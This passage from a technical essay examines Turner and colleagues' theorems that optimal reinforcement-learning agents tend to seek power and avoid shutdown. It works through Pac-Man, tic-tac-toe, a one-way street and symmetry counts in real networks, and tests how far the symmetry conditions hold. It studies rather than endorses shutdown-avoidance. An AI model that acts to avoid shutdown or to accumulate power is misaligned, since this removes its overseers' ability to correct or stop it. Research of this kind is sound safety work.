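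Turner conceded that the original claim was underspecified and restated it to say that most agents will not break the vase *at once*, though they may well break it eventually. Turner thought both of them had a correct point, and that Ofer's was about where a patient agent ends up under certain models. Ofer thought the same flip worked against the restated claim. Turner answered that one can't simply map one set of states to another when the argument has to hold at every discount rate, and drew a diagram. The thread ends with Ofer saying that the diagram was unclear.

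We can settle much of this question with a small model of a room that has a vase and two spots where the robot can stand. The robot's first move takes it to spot 1, and it can choose to break the vase on the way. At every later step it can stay or switch spots, and either way it can break the vase if the vase is still whole. It can't repair a broken vase.

Flipping the bit maps every journey after breaking the vase to one after not breaking it, with the same steps at the same times. The agent never returns to the start, and there is no third action. Not breaking the vase at first also gives the agent an extra option. It can stand at spot 1 beside the intact vase and then break it on the way to spot 2. This option is strictly best if "spot 2, broken" has the highest reward, "spot 1, intact" has the next highest, and the other two states have very little. So Proposition 6.9 applies, and Turner's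 restated claim is true here at every discount rate. Under independent uniform rewards, a very patient robot spares the vase on its first move with probability 5/8, but it ends up with a broken vase half the time, as Ofer's flip implies.

Ofer's flip fails against the restated claim because it doesn't always turn a function that favours waiting into one that favours breaking. For example, if a function gives 1 to "spot 2, broken", 0.5 to "spot 1, intact" and 0 to everything else, the robot should wait a step before breaking the vase. Flipping the bit moves the 1 to "spot 2, intact" and the 0.5 to "spot 1, broken". At γ = 0.9, waiting is now worth 8.1 and breaking at once 4.5, so the robot should still wait.

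But if the room is a single spot, Ofer is also right about immediate breaking. Breaking the vase one step late is then a weighted average of breaking it now and never breaking it, so that option is dominated. This leaves nothing useful outside the copy, and the two actions tie in every orbit. Turner's result requires a room where doing something else before breaking the vase can be better.

Lemma E.49 may not cover the gridworld Turner had in mind. Turner wrote "suggest" rather than "prove" and explained in a note that the lemma's preconditions may fail, depending on the details of the dynamics. Turner thought this was probably unimportant, but acknowledged that the argument "may barely not apply to this gridworld". Ofer had asked whether the robot can stand in the same cell as the intact vase. If it can't, breaking the vase gives the robot a new place to stand. The state in which the robot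 stands among the shards then has no counterpart under the flip, so the obvious copy fails. Turner expected the argument to work if the robot could move the vase around without destroying it. The reachability condition may also fail, for instance if the robot can turn away, walk around the room and approach the vase from the other side.

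## Checking for an exact copy when only the long-run average counts

The differences in timing that prevent an exact copy when γ is below 1, such as an extra corridor on one side, don't matter at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove three results for this case, and all three require only that the destinations match, whatever the routes to them.

### The three results

Write RSD(s) for the set of RSDs available from state s, and RSD_nd(s) for those that some reward function makes strictly best.

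By Proposition 6.12, if RSD(s) contains an exact copy of RSD_nd(s′), then at γ = 1 state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions. If RSD_nd(s) also has a member outside the copy, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most of these distributions.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of destinations, D and D′, both available from the same state s. If D contains an exact copy of D′, and the RSDs in D and D′ share no states with any other member of RSD_nd(s), then for most reward distributions the highest average reward is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′. The result does not hold with D and D′ swapped if D has a member outside the copy that some reward function makes strictly best.

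The eight-state environment shows why the theorem does not allow shared states. Let D′ be shutting down and D be settling in the lower left state. Each is a single state with weight 1, so a swap matches them. But under independent uniform rewards, shutting down is optimal with probability 0.24 and settling in the lower left state with probability 0.20. This happens because the agent can also alternate between the two left states, which is better than settling in the lower one whenever the upper one has the higher reward. Shutting down has no such competing option. Including both left-hand options in D satisfies the condition, and the probabilities are then 0.29 for the left room and 0.24 for shutdown, as the theorem requires.

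Corollary 6.14 compares a single 1-cycle with everything else the agent could do in the long run. No options are left over, so the condition about shared states holds automatically. The only remaining requirement is a second 1-cycle that the agent can reach with certainty. Most reward functions then make it at least as good to end up somewhere other than the first 1-cycle. If there is also a third such 1-cycle, the reverse is false.

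This result concerns where the agent stays, and the agent may still pass through the state. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle on that exact spot, but it may cross it many times a day. But an agent can't pass through a terminal state, so if most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, they also make it optimal never to enter that state. Turner and colleagues use this step to reach their conclusion about shutdown.

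### Counting places to stay

In a deterministic environment, an agent that stays in one state forever (a 1-cycle) has a recurrent state distribution (RSD) with a 1 for that state and zeros everywhere else. Swapping two states turns any such vector into any other. So if one action leads to k states where the agent can stay and another leads to m different ones, with no other long-run options, the second action's RSDs contain a copy of the first's exactly when m is at least k.

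The modeller can often leave longer cycles out of the check. If the agent can stand still at every state in a cycle, going round it is never strictly better than stopping at the best state. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stand still anywhere, the modeller therefore only needs to count states.

If the agent can't stand still, loops must match in length for one side to contain a copy of the other. Suppose going left leads to a permanent loop of two states and going right to a permanent loop of three. The RSDs have entries of 1/2 on the left and 1/3 on the right, so neither side contains a copy of the other. Neither left nor right is optimal for "most" reward functions, either. Of the functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, three favour right and two favour left. If the single reward is −1 instead, three favour left and two favour right. Under independent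 uniform rewards, the two actions are equally likely to be optimal.

Matching the lengths of the loops may not be enough for an exact copy. For example, two two-state loops that share a state cover three states in total, while two separate two-state loops cover four, so no relabelling turns one pair into the other.

Repetition in the environment can meet all these conditions at once. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move deterministically through three similar rooms. Its position consists of a room number and a place in the room. Changing the room number turns every loop in one room into a loop of the same length and shape in another. If one room is behind a one-way door and the other two are behind a second one-way door, the two-room side contains a copy of the one-room side, even if the robot can never stand still. Corridors of different lengths in front of the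 doors would not change this.

### Pac-Man and tic-tac-toe

In the Pac-Man position that Turner and colleagues discuss, going left takes Pac-Man straight into a ghost, and every other direction leaves thousands of RSDs within reach. The game-over state shows the final configuration, so this particular death is one 1-cycle among many. Corollary 6.14 then gives the result that most reward functions favour not going left. (The argument needs ghosts that move predictably, since otherwise Pac-Man can't be sure of reaching any given final configuration.)

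This is a weaker kind of self-preservation than it sounds, because the other game-over screens are also deaths. If a reward function gives its highest reward to a screen with Pac-Man caught in the top right corner, it is optimal to walk there and wait for a ghost. That function still counts as one for which avoiding the ghost on the left is optimal.

The count also depends on the screens being different. If the game showed the same blank screen after every death, all deaths would share one terminal state, and the corollary would apply only if the agent could stay in some other state, such as a "level cleared" screen. Running from the ghosts for ever would not qualify, because a chase that repeats every forty moves has an RSD with forty entries of 1/40, and no swap of states can turn that into an RSD with a single entry of 1.

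Turner also uses tic-tac-toe against a fixed opponent. The game then becomes a tree whose final boards are terminal states. To illustrate the count, suppose the opponent completes a line whenever it can and otherwise takes the first free square, reading from the top left. The agent starts in the centre, and the opponent takes the top left corner. The agent then takes the bottom right corner, and the opponent takes the top middle square, threatening to complete the top row.

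The agent now has five moves. Blocking in the top right corner leads to three possible final boards, two of them wins and one a loss. Each of the other four moves loses at once and leads to one final board. Theorem 6.13 therefore implies, as Turner puts it, that most reward functions favour blocking over any given losing move.

This result compares blocking with each losing move separately. Together, the four losing moves lead to four final boards, which contain a copy of the three reachable after blocking. The same theorem therefore implies that most reward functions favour losing immediately, by one of the four moves, over blocking. Under independent uniform rewards, blocking is optimal with probability 3/7, each losing move with probability 1/7, and losing immediately with probability 4/7.

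Someone who finds this absurd probably thinks that how the game was lost shouldn't matter. Merging the lost boards into one state would reflect that view. The agent can still reach the merged state after blocking, so at γ = 1 blocking becomes optimal under every reward function.

### How several copies give larger fractions

A single copy guarantees at least half of each orbit, so a tie is still possible. Turner and colleagues asked whether more symmetries would guarantee a larger share, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that they do.

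D contains *n copies* of D′ if there are n involutions, each of which maps D′ to its own copy inside D and leaves the other copies unchanged. If a reward function favours D′ over D, applying one of the involutions to its rewards gives the matching copy the high value that D′ had, and gives D′ that copy's old, lower value. The other copies keep their lower values. The new function therefore favours D, and the copy that is now strictly best shows which involution was used. Undoing that involution recovers the original function.

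Therefore, no two of the new functions are the same, whether they come from different originals or from different involutions. Each function that favours D′ has n partners of its own that favour D. So in every orbit, at least n/(n + 1) of the functions make D at least as good as D′.

The bound of three quarters for avoiding shutdown in the eight-state environment is the case n = 3, with one copy for each of the other three 1-cycles. Under independent uniform rewards, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.765. This is slightly above three quarters because the agent can also alternate in the left room, which the count of 1-cycles doesn't include.

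The bound tightens quickly as the number of reachable 1-cycles grows. If 999,999 other 1-cycles are reachable, at most one in a million members of any orbit can strictly favour a given terminal state. The 2022 paper suggests that reward functions favouring immediate death in Pac-Man may be this rare.

Counting whole copies gives a coarse bound, though. If the agent can reach two off states and three parked states, the parked states contain just one whole copy of the off states, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the orbit favours parking. The paper conjectures that the ratio in such cases is 3 to 2, and extends the conjecture to options that are not 1-cycles. For 1-cycles, one can check it by hand. If the five rewards are all different, each state gets the highest reward in equally many rearrangements, so three fifths of the orbit favours parking. If several states tie for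 the highest reward, the ratio is larger among the rearrangements where parking and switching off don't tie. The conjecture is therefore interesting mainly for more complicated options.

### The one-way street

All of these counts concern where an optimal agent ends up. Ofer used the example of a car on a one-way street to show that this may imply little about the agent's next action. The street has five states in a row. In each of the first four, the car can only stay or move to the next. The fifth state is terminal, and one can think of it as shutdown.

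At γ = 1, the car can end in any of five 1-cycles, and an optimal policy takes it to the one with the highest reward. A policy is a fixed rule, so one that stays in the first state keeps the car there forever. Staying is therefore optimal only if the first state has the highest reward of the five. If the rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, staying is optimal with probability 1/5 and moving on with probability 4/5.

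| Where the car is | POWER there | Probability that moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| State 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| State 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| State 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| State 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | no choice |

Every move lowers the car's POWER, but in each of the first three states moving on is still the more likely choice. The theorems imply both facts. Proposition 6.12 implies that the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions. The argument about several copies implies that at least four fifths of every orbit favours ending up beyond the first state, which requires moving. Ofer asked which condition of the paper's main claim this environment violates.

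Turner replied that the example supported the theory. The first four 1-cycles contain four copies of the last one, so at least four fifths of every orbit also favours stopping short of shutdown, and an optimal car typically drives some way down the street and parks.

Turner then combined the proposition and the theorem into a criterion for when POWER and optimal behaviour agree. The agent has to be at a fork, where two actions lead to sets of RSDs that don't overlap, and one set has to contain a copy of the other. In that case, the action with the larger set tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The street has no such fork at its first state, because everything the car can reach by moving on, it can also reach from where it stands. The same kind of overlap occurs in the earlier environment where the action leading to POWER 3/4 is optimal less often than the one leading to POWER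 2/3.

Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this better. Turner's reply seems right about shutdown, since avoiding a terminal state depends on where the agent ends up. But the guarantee also depends on the starting state. A car that is already in the fourth state has only two 1-cycles left, so the corollary allows a tie, and shutdown is optimal half the time. Ofer is right to dispute the broader claim that optimal agents keep their options open, because most optimal agents on this street give up options at nearly every opportunity. Predicting the next action requires finding a fork first.

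### Discount rates just below 1

Real training setups usually discount reward at least slightly, so it matters whether these results still hold when γ is 0.99 or 0.999 instead of 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ up to and including γ = 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some reward distribution, it also does under that distribution when γ is close enough to 1.

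The paper proves less about optimal behaviour. The probability that an option is optimal approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, but that limit describes agents that still use the rewards along the way to break ties between equal long-run averages. The average-reward theorems ignore those rewards. The paper leaves the connection between this limit and the probability of being optimal for average reward to future work. It also conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

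When rewards have a continuous distribution, two different RSDs have the same average reward with probability zero, so there is almost always a single best RSD. Because there are finitely many policies, a sufficiently patient agent at a fork takes the branch that leads to that RSD. The probability of taking each branch therefore approaches its value at γ = 1 as γ approaches 1.

The "most" statement can fail as soon as γ drops below 1. Suppose that an agent can shut down at once or go through a passage of two states, where it can't stop, to a room with two states where it can stay. At γ = 1, the room offers two places to stay and shutdown offers one, so at least two thirds of every orbit makes staying on at least as good as shutting down. Now take the six reward functions that give −1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. If the −1 is on either passage state, the agent does best to shut down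 at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the −1 is on the shutdown state, it does best to stay on. The other three functions are ties. Two functions therefore favour shutdown and only one favours staying on, so the claim that most reward functions favour staying on is false at every such γ, however close to 1.

In the same environment with independent uniform rewards, the probability that staying on is optimal changes much more smoothly with γ. It equals 1/2 + γ²/6, so it is above 1/2 for every positive γ, is 0.663 at γ = 0.99, and reaches 2/3 at γ = 1.

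How patient an agent has to be depends on its reward function. Suppose shutdown has reward 1, the better of the two room states has reward 1.001 and the passage has reward 0. Staying on gives the higher long-run average, but it is optimal only once γ exceeds about 0.9995. Shrinking the 0.001 difference moves this threshold arbitrarily close to 1, so no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

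## How often exact symmetries occur in games, networks and noisy environments

Nobody seems to have taken a collection of environments, such as the games and robot tasks on which researchers train agents, and counted how many meet this condition by containing an exact copy of one option inside another. The evidence is therefore indirect, consisting of the opinions of people who have worked with the theorems, a few cases that can be solved by hand, a general argument about probabilities, and counts of other kinds of symmetry. On this evidence, exact copies are probably common where outcomes are certain or where the same chance events occur on both sides of a choice, but they are very rare where every chance event has its own odds.

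### Regular layouts and shutdown

Turner accepts that not all environments have the right symmetries, but thinks most of the ones people consider do. One of the two features of such environments that Turner and colleagues point to is regularity, as in the three similar rooms of the previous section, where changing the room number produces a copy. Changing a single other factor in a state's description often has the same effect.

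For example, suppose a robot controls ten on/off switches and can leave them alone once they are set as it wants. It can also permanently break the first switch. There are 1,024 settings with the first switch intact and 512 with it broken. Replacing "broken" with "off" turns each of the 512 into one of the 1,024, and replacing "broken" with "on" turns it into another. The intact settings therefore contain two copies of the broken ones, so at γ = 1, ending up with the switch intact is at least as good as ending up with it broken for at least two thirds of the reward functions in every orbit.

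The other feature is shutdown, which Turner noted automatically meets the requirement of separate destinations because an agent that is off can't do anything else. Corollary 6.14 then requires only a second 1-cycle, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely. If there is one and "off" is a single terminal state, the rest of the environment can be as irregular as a maze in which no two corridors are alike.

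Adam Shimi also thought the long-run results cover a wide class of environments. Shimi called the class for discounted reward quite restrictive, because every journey needs an exact match, but described the long-run class as environments in which some action leads to more infinite-horizon behaviours than another. Shimi found this intuitive and thought it captured many real situations in which people worry about power. Ofer objected to descriptions of this kind because a larger set of options does not always contain a copy of the smaller one, as with the loops of two and three states in the previous section. Rohin Shah wrote in a newsletter summary of the results that people still disagreed about whether good models of an environment would have such symmetries.

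Turner's examples are the room with the vase, Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and SafeLife, a grid-based benchmark in which the agent can permanently destroy patterns of green cells. Turner said SafeLife "requires a bit of squinting". The vase and Pac-Man examples also have caveats, as earlier sections showed, and tic-tac-toe needs an opponent with a fixed strategy. Turner also reported almost always being able to use the theorems to reason about a newly imagined environment. This is some evidence that the theorems are useful, but people tend to imagine simple, tidy environments.

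Turner concedes that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the symmetry condition. They are a poor guide to designed environments, probably because they rarely have a shutdown state for an agent to avoid. In an environment with 1,000 states and two actions in each, where every action leads to a state picked at random, a state is terminal only if both its actions lead back to it. The probability of that is one in a million, so the expected number of terminal states is 0.001, and nearly all such environments have none.

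### A ghost that moves at random

A randomly generated environment can still be deterministic. Ofer's complaint was about random transitions, where the same action from the same state can lead to different states.

Ofer's first case is a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost moves at random at every step. The game-over screen shows where each ghost is, so a living Pac-Man can't be sure of ending on any particular screen. Each of Pac-Man's RSDs that ends in death now spreads its weight over several screens, whereas the RSD of a game-over screen is a single 1, so no relabelling can match them. Corollary 6.14 therefore doesn't apply. Nor does Proposition 6.12, if one uses it to compare the POWER of a game-over screen with that of a live position. (Both would apply again if Pac-Man could be sure of clearing the level and the final screen then showed no ghosts.)

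Tic-tac-toe has the same weakness. In the position from the previous section, blocking in the top right corner keeps the game going and every other move loses at once. Suppose the opponent still completes a line whenever it can, but otherwise chooses a free square at random. Each losing move still leads to one final board with certainty. After the block, the opponent has four free squares to choose from. A final board that the agent could reach with certainty would have to fit all four replies, so the opponent would have to hold all four squares, which is impossible because the players take turns. The options after blocking therefore no longer include a copy of any losing move's outcome.

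Ofer concluded that the condition is usually hard or impossible to meet even in toy environments with randomness. That conclusion is a little hasty for Pac-Man, because the final screen after dying on the left is also random. Suppose the random ghost wanders round a distant ring of corridor, stepping forwards or backwards with equal probability. If Pac-Man dies on this step, the final screen shows that ghost in one of two places, with probability 1/2 each. Suppose also that going right leads to a safe corner next to a ghost that never moves. Pac-Man can wait there until the random ghost returns to the cell it occupies now, and then step into the stationary ghost. The final screen then shows the random ghost in one of the same two places, with the same probabilities.

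This is an exact match, and waiting carries no penalty at γ = 1, so we can use Theorem 6.13 to compare the two moves after all. The match holds even if the ghost's odds are unequal, because the same ghost leaves the same cell in both cases. However, Pac-Man must be able to wait safely for as long as necessary.

Ofer also asked for an example of an environment where every transition is random and the main claim applies. The candy environment becomes one if a fair coin is tossed at every step, forever, and the state includes the latest result. Taking candy now gives an RSD with probability 1/2 on each of "candy, heads" and "candy, tails". Waiting and then taking chocolate gives an RSD with probability 1/2 on each of the two chocolate states. Swapping candy with chocolate and leaving the coin unchanged maps one RSD exactly onto the other, so Theorem 6.13 applies at γ = 1.

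The coin has to be recorded both after taking candy and after waiting. If the modeller records it with the chocolate and the hug but lumps everything after taking candy into one state, candy has an RSD with a single 1, which nothing after waiting can match. The same mismatch occurs when a modeller represents shutdown as a single "off" state but lets the weather keep changing while the robot is running. A single "off" state makes the symmetry condition easy to meet in a deterministic world but can make it impossible to meet in a noisy one.

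### A probability that appears only once

In Ofer's second case, one action causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, a number that appears nowhere in the transitions that follow the other action. The other action leads to more options, but Ofer argued that the theorems still don't apply.

Suppose that the risky action leads to a single room if the agent survives, while the safe action lets the agent choose any of a thousand rooms, and that the agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. The risky action's RSD puts probability 0.7515746 on death and 0.2484254 on the survivor's room. Every RSD after the safe action puts probability 1 on a single room. No relabelling can match the risky action's RSD to any of these, even with a million rooms instead of a thousand.

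As with the coin toss between chocolate and a hug in the first section, there is a copy if the agent may choose at random, which the published definitions leave out. If it chooses the first room with probability 0.7515746 and the second with probability 0.2484254, swapping death with the first room and the survivor's room with the second gives an exact copy. The swap argument still works when such policies are included, and they don't affect which action is optimal, because a mixture of rooms is never better than the best room in it. Ofer is right that the published theorem doesn't cover this case, but a slightly modified theorem would.

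The same change doesn't help when the outcomes after the safer action are also uncertain, because a policy can add randomness but can't remove the environment's. In tic-tac-toe against the random opponent, for instance, no mixture of strategies after the block leads to one board with certainty.

### When probabilities can vary freely

Exact matches are unlikely when both sides are noisy. For example, going left takes an agent to a machine that gives it prize 1 with probability p and prize 2 otherwise. Going right lets it choose between two machines. One gives prize 3 with probability q and prize 4 otherwise, and the other gives prize 5 with probability r and prize 6 otherwise. Each prize is a terminal state.

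The right side contains a copy of the left only if p equals q, 1 − q, r or 1 − r. If each combination of p, q and r is a point in a cube, these four equations describe four flat sheets through it. The sheets have no volume (mathematicians say they have *measure zero*), so a point picked at random has probability zero of landing on one. A mixed policy over the two machines on the right doesn't produce a copy either, because it spreads the probability over four prizes and the left machine has only two.

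The same reasoning applies to any finite environment in which the possible transitions are fixed and their probabilities vary independently. There are finitely many deterministic policies and involutions, so one RSD could match another in only finitely many ways. Each entry of an RSD is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, so each possible match amounts to a set of polynomial equations. A polynomial equation holds either for all values of its variables or only on a set of measure zero, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero. So for almost every choice of probabilities, the only exact copies are those that would exist whatever the probabilities were. The same argument works for γ below 1, with visit distributions in place of RSDs.

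Copies that exist whatever the probabilities are come in several kinds:

- If the relevant transitions are certain, there is nothing to vary. This covers every deterministic environment.
- At γ = 1, chance may delay the agent without affecting where it ends up. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip reaches its parking place later, but its RSD there is still 1. (With discounting, the match generally fails.)
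- The smaller set of options may already be part of the larger set, so that no relabelling is needed, as on the one-way street.
- The same chance event may occur on both sides, as it does when Pac-Man waits for the random ghost to return.

The argument also assumes that the probabilities are independent of one another, and in many environments they are not. If one line of code makes a robot slip 10% of the time on every tile, changing the odds in one room changes them in all the others. Disease models work in much the same way. Ward (2021), in *Dimension-reduction of dynamics on real-world networks with symmetry*, derived formulas for how far symmetry can shrink the state space of random processes on real networks, including models of epidemics and voting. Suppose that ten people each have contact only with the same eleventh person, and that all ten have the same rates of infection and recovery.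 The ten are exactly interchangeable, even though every transition involves chance. They can be infected or healthy in 1,024 combinations, but a modeller only needs to record how many are infected, which takes 11 states.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. Ofer claims that the theorems can almost never be applied to stochastic environments. This is right if every chance event has its own odds, but too strong for a simulator whose randomness is regular because it follows one rule throughout. Physical environments are probably closer to the first case, since no two real floors, for example, are exactly equally slippery.

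Rounding can also create matches. If somebody picks p, q and r independently from the whole percentages between 1% and 99%, the right side contains a copy of the left about 4% of the time. With seven decimal places, as in Ofer's example, this falls to about four in ten million. A copy that exists only because the modeller rounded the probabilities is a feature of the model rather than the environment. The next section discusses whether the conclusion would also hold for the unrounded probabilities.

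### Symmetry in graphs

Mathematicians have long studied the related question of how often a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) has a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of the points that leaves every link in place. Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that most large graphs have none and are about as far from having one as a graph can be. This distance is the number of links one must add or remove to create a symmetry, and for most graphs with n points it is close to n/2.

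This number is roughly how many changes it takes to make two points interchangeable, meaning that they have the same links to every other point. In a random graph, the links of two points differ for about half of the other points, and each difference takes one change to remove. A graph of 1,000 points therefore needs about 500 changes, out of roughly 250,000 links. Satake, Sawa and Jimbo, in *Erdős-Rényi theory for asymmetric digraphs*, extended the measure to graphs whose links have a direction, which are closer to the state diagrams of an MDP.

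Real networks tend to have far more symmetries than random ones. In *Symmetry in Complex Networks*, MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson (2008) examined 20 real networks, including protein interactions, the internet and the US power grid, and found symmetries in all of them. An email network of 1,133 people had the fewest, 1.5 billion. For the internet, with 22,332 points, the number of symmetries has more than 11,000 digits.

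A network can have a very large number of symmetries even when few of its points are interchangeable. The email network has 15 pairs of interchangeable people and six interchangeable trios, and every combination of rearrangements counts as a separate symmetry. That gives 2¹⁵ × 6⁶, or about 1.5 billion, although only 48 of the 1,133 people can change places. MacArthur and colleagues found that most of the symmetry came from such small groups, typically several points whose only link is to the same hub. They connect this with how networks grow, since a network that gains one point at a time tends to have tree-like regions, and trees often have identical branches at the same fork.

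Ball and Geyer-Schulz (2018), in *How Symmetric Are Real-World Graphs?*, examined a larger sample of 902 graphs from an online repository and found symmetries in 630 of them (70%). None of the 36 graphs in one benchmark set was symmetric, as expected for graphs generated from a random model. The 70% figure depends heavily on small graphs of proteins, which make up 575 of the 975 graphs in the breakdown by category (which includes some duplicates). Of these protein graphs, 479 are symmetric, compared with 188 of the other 400 graphs (47%). A later paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Graph Symmetry on Clustering*, reports symmetry in over 70% of an enlarged set of 1,699 graphs and notes that many of the asymmetric graphs in the first study were artificial.

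These counts do not show that about 70% of environments satisfy the symmetry condition, partly because most of the graphs lack the features that make an MDP hard to match. MacArthur and colleagues removed weights and directions from the links before counting. Ball and Geyer-Schulz left weighted graphs and graphs with loops out of their main count, because simplifying such graphs can add symmetries that the originals lack. In their example, a plain square of four points has eight symmetries, including the relabelling that changes nothing. Giving the links different weights reduces this to four, and adding a loop to one corner leaves only that relabelling. In an MDP, the weights are transition probabilities and a loop marks a state where the agent can stay, and the theorems depend on both. When Ball and Geyer-Schulz did simplify the excluded graphs, 634 of the resulting 797 were symmetric,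 a higher share than in the main count.

The other difficulty is that a copy doesn't need a symmetry of the whole graph, as the first section explained, and such a symmetry may not supply a useful copy. In the candy environment, the only symmetry of the whole graph swaps chocolate with the hug. These are two interchangeable points attached to the same hub, like most of the symmetric groups in real networks. Swapping them doesn't help to compare taking candy with waiting, because both treats are available only after waiting. The counts for graphs could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for environments, and there is no obvious way to correct them. At most, they show that exact symmetry need not be rare in real structures just because it is rare in random ones.

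### Symmetry in decision processes

*Efficiently Exploiting Symmetries in Real Time Dynamic Programming* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2007) states that MDPs for real-world problems show considerable redundancy, especially in the form of symmetries. The paper makes this claim to motivate a faster planning algorithm and does not base it on a count.

It might still be feasible to count how often exact symmetries occur. In *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008) proved that finding the symmetries of an MDP is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Existing software solves the graph problem well in the average case. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran showed how to translate an MDP into a graph and used a standard program, nauty, to find its symmetries. MacArthur and colleagues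 used the same program for their networks.

But this method looks for symmetries of the whole MDP, which is a different task from searching for a copy. A direct search for a copy compares lists of visit distributions or RSDs, which can mean going through a very large number of policies. With two actions in each of 50 states, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵, although many of them may produce the same vector. Looking for one state diagram inside another might avoid the list, but finding one graph inside another is NP-complete in general. People checking the condition by hand have mostly used shortcuts, such as counting 1-cycles or changing one factor of the state.

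More recent work in reinforcement learning uses symmetry to make training more efficient. If rotating a room by 90 degrees changes nothing relevant to the task, an agent can reuse what it learned about reaching a goal to the north when the goal is to the east. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bounds on how much experience an agent needs when its environment has such symmetries. The paper assumes the symmetries exist, so its bounds are not evidence of how often they occur.

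*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite premise, that real-world environments "almost never" have full symmetry because dynamics, limits on a robot's movements and reward design usually break it somewhere. One experiment added fixed obstacles to a grid world to break its four-fold rotational symmetry. As the number of obstacles rose, an agent that assumed perfect symmetry got worse much faster than the others. In a robot-arm task with collisions and free rotation of the gripper, agents that assumed perfect symmetry became unstable or failed to learn. Such agents did best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot whose symmetry is nearly exact.

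The paper's "almost never" is an informed judgment about robotics. The paper does not count environments, and it deliberately adds the obstacles in its grid world. Its symmetry condition is also stricter than the one in the power-seeking theorems, because both transitions and rewards must stay the same under every rotation. The theorems don't assume a particular reward function, and they require only that one set of options contain a copy of another.

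A single obstacle can break an exact symmetry. Suppose that two one-way doors lead to identical rooms, each a nine-by-nine grid, and that the agent can move between neighbouring cells or stand still. An obstacle in one cell of the left room, away from the door, means the rooms are no longer interchangeable. But the agent can still do everything in the right room that it can do in the left, move for move. The right room therefore contains an exact copy of the left one at every discount rate, and its extra open cell breaks the tie between them.

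If each room has an obstacle in a different place, this cell-for-cell match fails. For γ below 1, there is then usually no exact copy unless a reflection lines the obstacles up. At γ = 1, each room still has 80 cells where the agent can stop (assuming the obstacles don't cut any off), so each contains a copy of the other.

Slippery floors can make the symmetry condition harder to meet. If the agent slips only while moving, it will still reach any cell eventually, and the count of 80 cells in each room still works at γ = 1. If it can also slip while standing still, no cell is a 1-cycle any more, and an exact copy would require at least that the two floors have exactly the same odds of a slip.

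## What survives when the copy is only approximate

The theorems don't apply to an environment that has an exact copy only after rounding, however small the rounding error. But it would be odd if a conclusion about shutdown depended on the seventh decimal place of a probability. Turner argued in a forum exchange with Ofer that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems.

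Turner called the argument a quick sketch. It assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. A small change in the available visit distributions should then only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. If an action was extremely likely to be optimal before the change, it still is afterwards, so most orbits must still favour it. This result is weaker than the theorems, which cover every orbit.

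Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work, and nobody seems to have published a proof for them since, although Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the same model. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead studies slightly changed environments using a distance called the bisimulation metric. The calculations below are therefore not taken from the literature, but they need little more than the original swap argument.

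### A robot with unreliable steering

A robot can switch itself off for good or drive to a junction. At the junction it steers towards a left dock or a right dock, and it stays forever in whichever it reaches. With probability δ ≤ 1/2, the steering fails and the robot ends up in the other dock. At γ = 1, only the rewards of the three end states matter.

If the steering is perfect, the docks contain two exact copies of "off", and the theorems apply. If δ is above 0, there is no exact copy, because the RSD of "off" puts all its weight on one state, while steering left puts 1 − δ on the left dock and δ on the right one. Choosing the direction at random doesn't produce an exact copy either, because it only spreads the weight more evenly.

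Under independent uniform rewards, unreliable steering makes little difference. The robot steers for the better dock, so driving on is worth 1 − δ times the better dock's reward plus δ times the worse dock's. The better of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so driving on is worth 2/3 − δ/3 on average. The reward for "off" is also uniform, so it falls below any number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, and driving on is therefore optimal with probability 2/3 − δ/3. At δ = 0.01 this probability is 0.663, compared with 0.667 for perfect steering.

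The "most" statement has to hold in every orbit, and a steering failure once in a billion trips is enough to make it false.

| Rewards of off, left, right | Switching off is worth | Driving on is worth | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 − δ | switch off, by δ |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 − δ | switch off, by δ |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | drive on, by 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | switch off, by 1 |
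| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 − δ | drive on, by 1 − δ |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 − δ | drive on, by 1 − δ |

The first three rows rearrange the same rewards. With perfect steering, the first two are ties and driving on wins in the third. Any δ above 0 breaks both ties in favor of switching off, which then wins in two of the three rows. (The full orbit also moves rewards to and from the start and the junction. If those two states also have a reward of 1, the orbit has five members, and the extra two are ties.) In the last three rows, the steering failures don't change any of the results.

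In the first orbit, switching off is better by only δ in two members, while driving on is better by 1 in one member. So driving on still has the higher average value across the orbit for any δ below 1/2.

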